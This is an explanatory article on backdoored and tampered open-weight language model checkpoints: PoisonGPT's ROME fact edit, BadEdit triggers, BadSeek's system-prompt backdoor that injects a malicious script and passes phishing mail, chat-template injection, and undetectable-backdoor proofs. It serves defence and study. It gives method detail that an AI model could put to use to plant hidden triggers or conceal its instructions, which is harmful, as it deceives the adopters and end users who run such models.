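# Tampered Model Checkpoints: Hidden Changes of Behavior in Released Weights

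## What a model release contains and where it can be altered

A model checkpoint is a saved set of weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, together with the files needed to run the network. Some developers, including Google, release "open-weight" models, whose checkpoints anyone can download. A publisher uploads the files to a hub, a hosting site for models, of which Hugging Face is the largest. An adopter downloads them and runs the model on its own hardware. The publisher is often not the developer, because anyone can change an open-weight model and upload the result as a new checkpoint.

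A tampered release is a checkpoint whose behavior someone has changed in a way that its publisher conceals or misstates. The model might give false answers on one topic, or write unsafe code when a request contains a certain phrase, but still score as well as before on the benchmarks that adopters consult. Concealment distinguishes tampering from ordinary modification. People often alter open-weight models for good reasons, and most of them say what they changed.

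Concern about tampered models predates today's language models. Training an image classifier was expensive, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a trained network. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a classifier trained to recognize US street signs normally but to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign bore a particular sticker. Tests on ordinary images would have shown accuracy fall by less than 1%. After the classifier was retrained on Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

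### From the developer to the adopter's machine

Google developed and released Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, in the usual way. It first trained a network to continue text and published it as *gemma-4-31B*. It then trained that network further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and published the result in a separate repository, *gemma-4-31B-it*. The second repository takes up 62.6 GB, nearly all of it weights.

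| Part of the release | Size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in two files | 49.8 GB and 12.8 GB | The trained numbers |
| Tokenizer | 32.2 MB | Cuts text into numbered pieces and turns them back into text |
| Chat template | 18.7 kB | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
| Configuration | 4.6 kB | Gives the network's dimensions, such as the number of layers |
| Generation settings | 208 bytes | Default rules for picking each next piece of text |
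| Model card | 28 kB | A description for human readers |

Few people run the model in this form. According to *Gemma 4*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that republishes models in smaller versions, the full weights need 62 GB of memory, while a version with about four bits per weight needs 17 to 20 GB. The smaller version fits on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Developers mostly leave it to others to quantize the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision.

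One of those others is Atomic Chat, which makes an app for running models offline. According to Atomic Chat's *Gemma 4 31B*, the publisher downloaded Google's weights and used the open-source program llama.cpp to convert them to GGUF, a file format common for quantized models. It then ran sample text through the model to estimate which weights matter most, and rounded the weights to a range of precisions. The version it recommends is 18.7 GB.

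The adopter receives a GGUF file instead of Google's original folder. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF and interaction with Transformers*, a GGUF file usually contains the configuration, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the weights. The chat template is in the file too. Atomic Chat wrote its own model card, but the benchmark scores on it are Google's results for the original model, not measurements of the files Atomic Chat offers. Atomic Chat says this openly and adds that the recommended version and larger ones stay within a point or two of those scores.

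The hub lists 255 quantized versions of this model, including Atomic Chat's. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. Adopters therefore depend on many volunteers and small companies, and they tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety. Using a single version can mean trusting more than one of these parties. The card for *Qwen3.6 27B Calibrated*, a compressed version of a different model, compares it only with Unsloth's 8-bit file and not with the developer's own weights, so anyone who trusts that comparison is also trusting Unsloth.

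Releases also change after publication. Google revised the chat template in its repository about four months after uploading the weights, fixing how it handles missing values and the boundaries between turns. A GGUF file from before that date carries the older template unless its publisher rebuilt it, so two copies of the same model can differ even if nobody has tampered with either.

### How weights become text

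Microsoft describes weights as "large tables of numbers" in an introduction to its research on backdoors. Gemma 4 31B has 30.7 billion of these numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up about 61 GB, almost the whole download.

To produce a reply, the software first applies the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of about 262,000 entries. A table in the weights assigns each token a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through 60 layers. Gemma, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, so each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, with weights that determine how much each earlier token counts. The second transforms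 each token's list separately. Both consist largely of multiplying by tables of weights, with simple nonlinear functions in between.

After the last layer, one more multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

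The generation settings control how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. Google recommends a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged (a lower value would favor the most likely tokens). It also recommends considering only the 64 most probable tokens and, among those, only the smallest group that together holds 95% of the probability. These settings are stored in a 208-byte file, and changing it can alter the model's behavior even if the weights are untouched.

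### What fine-tuning, adapters and quantization change

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. The training program measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. The resulting checkpoint, also called a fine-tune, has the same number of weights in the same arrangement as the base model, but with different values, so a fine-tune for medical questions and one with a hidden fault look alike as files.

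A LoRA adapter gets a similar effect with far fewer new numbers. It leaves a table of weights W unchanged and stores two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W when the model runs, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million entries. An adapter whose B has 16 columns and whose A has 16 rows needs only 131,072 numbers for that table, under 1% as many. A publisher can share the adapter as a small separate file, or add BA into W and upload an ordinary-looking full checkpoint. Nothing in the full checkpoint marks which part of each weight came from the adapter.

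Quantization rounds the weights. Typically, the program divides them into small blocks, stores one scale for each block and keeps only a coarse step number for each weight. With four bits there are 16 possible steps. Atomic Chat's 18.7 GB file averages just under five bits per weight because the scales take up space and some tables keep higher precision. Almost every weight ends up slightly off its original value, so an adopter cannot simply check the quantized file against Google's original weights one by one.

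Quantization also changes a model's behavior more on some kinds of text than on others. localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* tested 53 quantized versions of the model from four uploaders on about 250,000 tokens of text. It used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is zero when they match. At eight bits, the divergence was 0.069 on science text but 0.466 on long documents, and it was also high on non-Latin scripts. All four uploaders' 8-bit versions gave identical results, as expected when the same rounding is applied to the same weights. The benchmark compared the versions with Unsloth's 16-bit conversion rather than Google's own files, so it measures the effect of rounding and would not show a fault already present in the conversion. Because an untampered quantized copy can drift from the original this unevenly, a large deviation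 on one kind of text is weak evidence of tampering.

### What a backdoor is, and how to measure one

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, an everyday phrase, a topic or a date. The target behavior is what the model does once triggered.

Gu and colleagues represent a backdoor's trigger as a function P that equals 1 for any input x containing the trigger and 0 for every other input. For a language model, a backdoor is a conditional policy. The model's next-token probabilities stay close to those of an untampered model when P(x) = 0, but follow a different distribution that favors the attacker's desired output when P(x) = 1. For example, a coding assistant might put nearly all its probability on safe code for ordinary requests and shift most of it to code with a security hole when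 the request mentions a certain company.

A backdoored network uses the same weights to do its ordinary work, recognize the trigger and produce the target behavior, so a reviewer can't find the rule by looking for an "if" statement, as they could in ordinary software. The condition is also less exact than the formula suggests. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often set off the behavior too.

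Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target behavior, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs that produce it. Suppose researchers give a backdoored coding model 200 requests containing the trigger and get unsafe code for 184, then give it 5,000 ordinary requests and get unsafe code for 5. The attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%, and the false trigger rate is 5/5,000, or 0.1%.

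Both figures need to be compared with the clean model's. If the base model already writes unsafe code for 20 of the same 200 triggered requests, the backdoor is responsible only for the rise from 10% to 92%. An attacker cares about the second rate as much as the first, because unsafe code that appears without the trigger can reveal the backdoor. If the second rate is 0.1%, a tester who tries 500 ordinary requests has about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

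Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate an attack success rate, so published figures generally come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. Instead, an adopter who runs a detector on an unfamiliar checkpoint needs to know the detector's false positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags.

### Where a release can be altered, and by whom

An attacker can change a model's behavior by altering the weights themselves. One method is to fine-tune the model on examples that pair a trigger with a target behavior. Another is to edit chosen weights directly, which is how PoisonGPT was given a false historical fact in 2023. The altered file still loads normally and contains only numbers, as it should.

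The files released with the weights are easier to tamper with. Fogel and colleagues showed that a few lines added to a chat template can insert hidden instructions into the model's input whenever a trigger phrase appears, without changing any weights. An altered tokenizer can change which tokens the model receives for a given word, and altered generation settings can make its output less reliable. Publishers use the model card to state which base model the checkpoint came from and what has changed since, so false claims about either usually appear there. The card has no effect on what the model computes.

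An attacker can also hide malware in the model file. The last few bits of a weight barely affect its value, and Fogel and colleagues point to earlier work that hid malware there without spoiling the model. One bit from each of Gemma's 30.7 billion weights would hold about 3.8 GB. Malware hidden this way does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, and the model's answers stay the same. Other malicious files can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads the model, as Microsoft notes. Ordinary malware scanners look for that kind of code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious program for them to find.

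Different attackers can make these changes at different points between the developer and the adopter. An impersonator uploads an altered copy under a name that adopters mistake for the developer's. A malicious fine-tuner publishes a useful model, such as one that really is better at legal drafting, but also trains a backdoor into it. This case is hard to check because the weights should differ from the base model's, so the adopter has to judge whether they differ only in the way the publisher describes. A re-packager converts or quantizes someone else's model and alters the weights or the template in the process. Fogel and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who only needs to be able to publish files that others will download.

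An insider works for the developer or the hub, or holds the credentials of someone who does. Insiders can include people outside the organization named on the repository. Google's Gemma repository, for example, has 11 contributors, and a Hugging Face employee is among those credited with its latest change. If an adopter can find the developer's original, comparing the download with it can expose an impersonator's changes and many of a re-packager's. The comparison fails against an insider because the altered file is the official one.

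## PoisonGPT and BadSeek: two public demonstrations of altered weights

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to prove where models come from, changed one fact in GPT-J-6B and uploaded the altered copy to Hugging Face. GPT-J-6B is an open-weight text model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. Mithril called its copy PoisonGPT. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, PoisonGPT answered Yuri Gagarin, who was the first person in space but never went to the moon.

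Mithril uploaded the model to an account named "EleuterAI", without the "h". Huynh and Hardouin concede in *PoisonGPT*, Mithril's own write-up of the project, that this part of the attack relied on a typing error, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real account. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model's page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page did not mention the false fact.

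Hugging Face disabled the repository for breaking its rules on deceptive content, after more than 40 downloads. There is no evidence that the upload fooled anyone, and Mithril's chief executive, Daniel Huynh, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the change and wanted to study it. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not said it would upload the model. It later pointed testers to a copy under its own name.

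In the post, Huynh and Hardouin mainly claim that benchmarks would not have caught the change. They ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language, and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy. This is weak evidence that the edit was precise. ToxiGen has nothing to do with the moon landing, so the score would hardly change even if the edit had damaged the model's answers about other astronauts. They also say that the model's other facts stayed the same, but give no measurements. Research on the editing method itself provides better evidence.

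### How ROME chooses where to edit

Mithril used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed to study how language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They focused on the feed-forward part of each layer, which transforms each token's list of numbers separately.

This part has two tables of weights. The first expands the token's list into a longer one, and a nonlinear function then suppresses most of the negative entries. The second table, W, compresses the longer list back to the original length, and the layer adds the result to what it already holds for that token. Meng and colleagues treat the longer list as a key, k, which represents what the text is about, and the output Wk as the value stored under that key, which is the information the layer adds. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, gives the example of a key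 that responds to the name of a security company and retrieves a value related to cybersecurity.

To find out which layers matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", a method they call causal tracing:

1. They ran it normally and recorded all its internal states.
2. They added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely as the next word.
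3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one internal state from the first run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state mattered for recalling the fact.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the normal runs and 8.5% in the noisy ones. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. When they restored only feed-forward outputs around that position, the gain peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 when they restored only attention outputs. Trodet repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with one sentence and found the same pattern.

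An attacker does not need to trace each fact, however, because ROME uses a preset layer for each model (layer 6 in GPT-J). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also found that the layer where tracing locates a fact can differ from the layer where editing works best.

### The rank-one update

The user gives ROME a sentence with a gap, the subject that fills the gap, and the new answer. In Mithril's edit, the subject was "first man who landed on the moon" and the answer was "Yuri Gagarin".

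ROME first computes the key k. It runs the model on texts that end with the subject, each with a different short random opening, and averages the keys it finds at the subject's last token. It then searches for a value v. This is a list of numbers that, if the layer produced it at that token, would make the model complete the sentence with the new answer. The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "[subject] is a", so that the subject keeps its other properties. No weights have changed yet. ROME changes them in one step:

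W' = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the original table and W' is the edited one. The key k and value v are columns of numbers, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. C = KKᵀ summarizes the keys that the model already uses, where K is a table with those keys as its columns. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Wk is what the original table returns for the key, so v − Wk is the correction needed. Dividing this correction by the denominator, which is a single number, gives the column L.

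The formula follows from a standard least-squares problem. Suppose W already stores the existing values V under the keys K with the smallest possible squared error, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. ROME finds the table W' that fits the same pairs as closely as possible while satisfying W'k = v exactly. Minimizing the error under this constraint with Lagrange multipliers gives W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from this one leaves (W' − W)C = Lkᵀ. Because C is symmetric, multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update. The requirement that W'k = v then determines L.

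The update is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one, like a LoRA adapter with a single column in B and a single row in A. In GPT-J, W has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 67 million entries, roughly 1% of the model. The update can change every entry, but 20,480 numbers are enough to describe it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this rank-one structure can help identify the edited layer.

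In a two-by-two example of the update, W and C are both the identity, the table that returns every input unchanged. The key k = (1, 0) should get the new value v = (0, 1). The denominator is 1, so L = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a table with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding that to W gives the edited table, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Input | Overlap with k | Output before | Output after |
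|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

For any input x, the output changes by L multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx. In this example, that number is the overlap between x and k, which is the product of their first entries plus the product of their second entries. An edit can be narrow because an input with no overlap keeps its old output. An input that partly resembles the key receives part of the change, even if the attacker doesn't want it to.

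GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries instead of two, so many more unrelated subjects can have keys that barely overlap. The C⁻¹ term also steers the change away from directions that are prominent in keys from ordinary text. But the key for "second man who landed on the moon" is probably close to the edited one, so the model could also get a question about Buzz Aldrin wrong.

### How far edits spill over, and how often they fail

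An edit like Mithril's might also make answers to related questions wrong, which could expose it, or it might fail when a user words the question differently, which could make it useless.

Meng and colleagues measured spillover by using ROME to write 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, one at a time. For each edit, they tested related subjects that shared the original answer. If the edit moved the Space Needle to Paris, for instance, they would test other landmarks in Seattle. The model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one in 83.0% of these tests before editing and 78.9% afterwards. Fine-tuning a single layer to insert the same facts reduced the figure to 10.3%, so ROME was much more precise.

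The loss of about four points probably understates the spillover. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that this kind of test counts a neighboring fact as intact unless the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. The probability of "Seattle" could fall from 90% to 40% without the test detecting it, as long as "Paris" stayed below 40%. A second common test compares the model's answers with a fixed answer key. The unedited Llama-3-8B matched the key on only about 33% of a sample of 2,000 questions, so a low score may have nothing to do with the edit. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's next-token scores before and after the edit instead of using an answer key. They use KL divergence only as a baseline and add their own measures, including some based on how the model ranks the possible tokens.

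Other recent work also finds more spillover than the early results suggested. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that earlier methods based on causal tracing did poorly at preserving facts that resembled the edited one but were unrelated to it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared five editing methods and found that unwanted changes were more frequent when a neighboring fact's key lay closer to the edited key. This fits the small example, though it is a correlation. Spillover has other causes too. According to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), two facts tend to change together if training on either would adjust the weights in a similar direction, even when the facts are logically unrelated or contradict each other.

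*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent editing methods often changed a fact without updating other facts that depend on it. ROME edits also work in one direction only, so a model that places the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's landmark. PoisonGPT might likewise credit Gagarin with the first moon landing and then describe Neil Armstrong's part in Apollo 11 correctly. Such contradictions would help only a tester who already suspected the topic.

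The evidence on rewording is less favorable to the attacker. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on three models and found that earlier studies had made success too easy. Those studies used "teacher forcing", which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer as it produces each new one, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors. When Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and had another language model judge the answers, average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%.

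ROME did better than that average. With false facts of the kind Meng and colleagues used, a slightly corrected version of ROME produced the intended answer to the edited question in 84% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, but in only 42% to 49% when the question was reworded. Meng and colleagues had reported 99.1% for rewordings in GPT-J, but they counted an edit as successful if the false answer was more probable than the true one, even if the model didn't write it.

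These averages matter less to an attacker than to someone who wants to keep a model's knowledge up to date. Mithril needed only one false fact, so it could have tried several versions of the edit, tested each with the questions students were likely to ask, and kept the best. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits, but performance collapsed when they made many edits to the same model, with success at about 10% after 1,000. Current methods are also much better suited to planting one false sentence than a false account of an event. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds that after an edit inserts a whole passage, models struggle to recall the new facts, especially the later ones, without the text that surrounded them during editing.

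### From a changed fact to a trigger

Anyone who asks PoisonGPT about the first moon landing can get the false answer. A backdoor would be more useful to an attacker if it responded to a trigger that ordinary users never type, whatever the rest of the text is about. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted ROME's approach to create such a backdoor.

A token's key depends on the words around it, so the same trigger has a different key in each sentence. Li and colleagues therefore collected 15 short examples, inserted a rare string of letters at a random point in each, and computed a separate key and value for each one. They also included the original examples with their correct answers, so that the edit would link the target behavior to the trigger and not to the rest of the text. They made the changes in small batches and spread them over three neighboring layers.

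In one test, GPT-J classified the sentiment of film reviews. When a review contained the trigger, the edited model always gave the attacker's label, "negative", and the clean model never did. On ordinary reviews, the edited model's accuracy was 64.3%, against 64.2% for the clean one. The edit took 380 seconds and changed tables holding about 3% of the model's weights. Fine-tuning with so few examples was less effective and did more damage to the model's other abilities. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 15 examples, the attack succeeded 74% of the time, and the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by about 25%.

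In GPT-2 XL, edits at any layer from 15 to 35 had success rates close to 100%, so an attacker has considerable freedom in choosing which layer to edit. The target behaviors were simple, though: a fixed label, a wrong answer about someone's mother tongue or a negative tone. Li and colleagues did not show that 15 examples are enough to make a model write convincing but unsafe code.

### BadSeek

In February 2025, a developer who posts as sshh12 used a different method to make BadSeek, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with a coding backdoor. The original is a coding model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion weights. The developer's post, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), responds to people who assumed a model was safe if they ran it on their own machines.

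BadSeek's backdoor works through the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before the user's messages. The developer wrote pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair was harmless, such as an instruction to act as a web developer, and the other gave the model a similar role but added a malicious instruction. The developer ran the malicious prompt through the original model's first layer and recorded the output, then trained that layer to produce nearly the same output from the harmless prompt. The later layers, which the developer left unchanged, then responded to the harmless prompt as if it contained the malicious instruction.

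This method needs no examples of malicious output. It changes only one of the model's 28 layers, which holds about 3% of the weights, and leaves the architecture and the code that runs the model unchanged. The developer reports using fewer than 100 system prompts, but this understates the size of the job. The settings on the model's card, *Backdoored Model*, list about 70 pairs and combine each with 200 ordinary user requests, for over 14,000 combinations. Even so, the developer reports that the work took only 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

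When an application told BadSeek to act as a web developer and a user asked for a page, the model could add a line that loaded a script from a domain belonging to BadSeek's creator. Any visitor's browser would then run whatever the script contained. In a second demonstration, an application used BadSeek to screen email for phishing, and the model classified messages from the same domain as safe, however malicious they were.

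The post calls the backdoor reliable but gives no attack success rate, and early users had mixed results. In the *Show HN* discussion of sshh12's announcement, one user tried the developer's own example and found no added script. Another got the script, but the output said the line had been included "as per your requirement". A careful reader would have noticed this remark, because the user had not asked for the line.

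Unlike Mithril, BadSeek's developer, sshh12, disclosed the backdoor in the first line of the model card and published all the prompt pairs there, so BadSeek is not a tampered release. The model Mithril disguised had only a trivial fault, whereas BadSeek could do real damage. Neither demonstration tested whether a dangerous model under a misleading name would end up in someone's product.

The developer considered several ways to detect such a model and thought none was reliable. Reviewing the model's code may come too late if a programmer runs it first, and a malicious change could be as small as one wrong character in a software package's name. Asking BadSeek to state its instructions works because it repeats the planted ones. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* argues that an attacker could easily train the model to recite the harmless version instead, though the developer did not demonstrate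 this.

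## Why weights cannot be reviewed like code or tested exhaustively

BadSeek's developer published the prompt pairs behind the backdoor, so anyone can check for it. An adopter who downloads an unfamiliar checkpoint has no such list. With ordinary software, the adopter could read the source code, rebuild the program to confirm that it came from that code, and test the result, but all three are much harder with weights.

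### What a reviewer can follow

Programmers write source code for other people as well as for computers. Functions and variables have names, comments explain them, and the version history shows who changed which line. A reviewer who wants to know whether a login program accepts a secret password can find the function that checks passwords, read each branch and trace where every value comes from. If one branch lets in anyone who types a particular string, the reviewer can read both the string and its effect in the code, without having to guess the string.

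Code reviewers still miss things. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, compression software found on most Linux systems, partly in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it only after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long. After he reported it, though, other engineers could analyze the code and work out what it did.

Weights cannot be read the way code can. A single weight, such as −0.0137 in row 812 of some table, has no name and no meaning of its own, because each behavior depends on many weights at once. An adopter who has the base model can subtract its weights from the released ones to see which tables changed, much as a code reviewer looks at changed lines, but the differences are also just numbers. BadSeek's changes are all in one layer, but a reviewer who knows this still cannot tell that the layer treats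 a harmless system prompt as if it were a malicious one.

People can sometimes work out what a network computes if someone designed it to be understood. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle in which the trading firm gave solvers every weight of a network that outputs 0 for almost all inputs. Solvers could not find an exception by brute force or by working backwards from a nonzero output, but some succeeded by reasoning about what the network was doing. An adopter has no reason to expect a trained language model to have such a tidy design.

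### No equivalent of a reproducible build

Some software projects support reproducible builds, in which independent people who compile the same source code with the same tools get bit-for-bit identical programs. If the published program matches theirs, an adopter knows that it was built from the code the reviewers read.

A checkpoint's equivalent of source code is the training data, the training program and all the random choices made during training. Developers of open-weight models seldom publish all of this, and few adopters could afford to repeat the training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2024 that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, took about 2.8 million GPU hours. Tampering takes far less computation. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by a team that entered a later Jane Street contest, the organizers apparently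 used 20,000 GPU hours, under 1% of the original figure, to train backdoors into three copies of that model.

Repeating the training would rarely produce the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics cards split long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. A tiny difference in one weight affects the next adjustment, and the weights in the two runs become increasingly different. A developer can force the order to stay fixed, but this usually slows training, and anyone checking the result would need matching hardware and software.

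Even if retraining reproduced the weights exactly, that would prove only that they came from the stated data. A reviewer would still have to establish that nobody had planted a few hundred bad examples in the training text, and DeepSeek-V3's contains 14.8 trillion tokens.

Quantization is easier to repeat than training, which is why four uploaders' 8-bit versions of Gemma could give identical results. Repeating the conversion can therefore expose an uploader who tampered with the model while converting it, but not a backdoor that was already in the original weights.

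### Trying every trigger

An adopter who can't find a backdoor by reading the weights could instead try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, three-token sequences. The table shows how long a search would take at a million tests a second.

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 0.15 seconds |
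| 2 | 2.25 × 10¹⁰ | 6.25 hours |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 107 years |
| 4 | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 16 million years |

With Gemma 4's larger vocabulary, the three-token search would take about 570 years. The assumed rate of a million tests a second is also optimistic, because the model has to write at least the start of a reply in each test. The trigger might work only in the system prompt, or only alongside a request for code. The tester also has to recognize the target behavior, and a missing security check is harder to notice than swearing.

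Testing every token can reveal a one-token trigger, as an experiment in *Warmup task* shows. The contestant fremko ran every token in the vocabulary through a small backdoored model from the Jane Street contest and compared its internal activity with the base model's. No token stood out. To test the method, fremko trained a similar model with three known triggers. The two emoji triggers ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens. The third trigger was a nonsense phrase of 11 tokens, and its individual tokens looked no different from noise, scoring 0.91 on average against a median of 0.87 for all tokens.

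The table overstates the problem in one respect. A tester does not need the exact trigger if similar inputs also set off the behavior, and attackers who want to remember a trigger tend to choose something meaningful. Search tools exploit both facts, but they don't always find a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that found prompts closely resembling a known trigger, none of which activated the backdoor.

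### What a clean test result establishes

Most adopters run a benchmark instead of searching for triggers. Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independently chosen inputs all give clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n clean tests, a statistician can set this chance to 5%, which gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

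For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

This bound holds only if the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the model receives in use. An attacker breaks that condition by deciding when to send the trigger. If a trigger appears in one of every billion ordinary requests, a benchmark of 14,000 similar requests has about a 0.0014% chance of including it. If all the answers are fine, the tester can conclude that the model fails on fewer than about 0.02% of ordinary requests, but the model can still fail every time the attacker sends the trigger. A clean model and a backdoored one are almost equally likely to pass, so passing should barely change an adopter's opinion about whether the model has a backdoor.

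Ordinary testing works better when the trigger is common. If one request in 1,000 mentions the company an attacker is targeting, a test of 3,000 realistic requests has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. A tester would still have to read the reply closely enough to notice the fault.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors can't be found by any efficient search, however clever, provided that certain widely held cryptographic assumptions are true. They studied classifiers, which assign each input to a category, in two settings.

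In the black-box setting, the tester can submit inputs and see the outputs, but can't see the weights. The attacker uses a digital signature scheme, the same technology that lets a phone confirm that an update came from its manufacturer. Only someone with the secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The attacker takes any classifier and adds a step that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. In an image, the signature could be hidden in pixel changes too small to see.

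The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient tester could find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. They disagree only on inputs with a valid signature, so the tester would have forged a signature without the secret key, which is infeasible if the scheme is secure. Common schemes aim to make forgery take about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) steps, whereas there are 3.4 × 10¹⁵ three-token triggers. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, and it applies to any classifier. However, someone who could see the weights might notice the signature check and know that something was wrong, even without being able to trigger the backdoor.

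In the white-box setting, where the tester has the complete weights and the training data, the proof covers only a few simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features. Its developer draws many random lists of numbers. The model computes each list's overlap with the input, in the sense used in the ROME example, and takes the cosine of the result. Training sets only how much each cosine counts toward the answer.

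A malicious developer draws the random lists so that each one's overlap with a secret list, s, is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about a whole number of turns plus a half, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, the cosine of 0.1 turns is 0.81. If adding s contributes 3.5 turns, the angle becomes 3.6 turns, and its cosine is −0.81. Reversing all the signs reverses the classifier's answer.

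The lists look like ordinary random draws to anyone who doesn't know s. A tester who could efficiently tell them apart could also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is hard because of its links to long-studied problems about grids of points in many dimensions. A record of the training would not help the tester, because the attacker changes only the random draws and then trains the model honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, based on the assumed difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis.

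Language models have many layers, and training sets the weights in all of them, so the white-box proof does not cover them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) goes further by covering networks that the developer has obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can efficiently distinguish two networks that compute the same function. It also defines undetectable backdoors for language models and shows how to build them if an attacker can hide a signal in natural-looking text. But known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow for a model with billions of weights, and an adopter expecting a normal Gemma or Qwen file would notice an obfuscated one. An attacker could instead set some of a transformer's weights by hand to carry out a cryptographic check. A reviewer might find that circuit but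 not an input that activates it.

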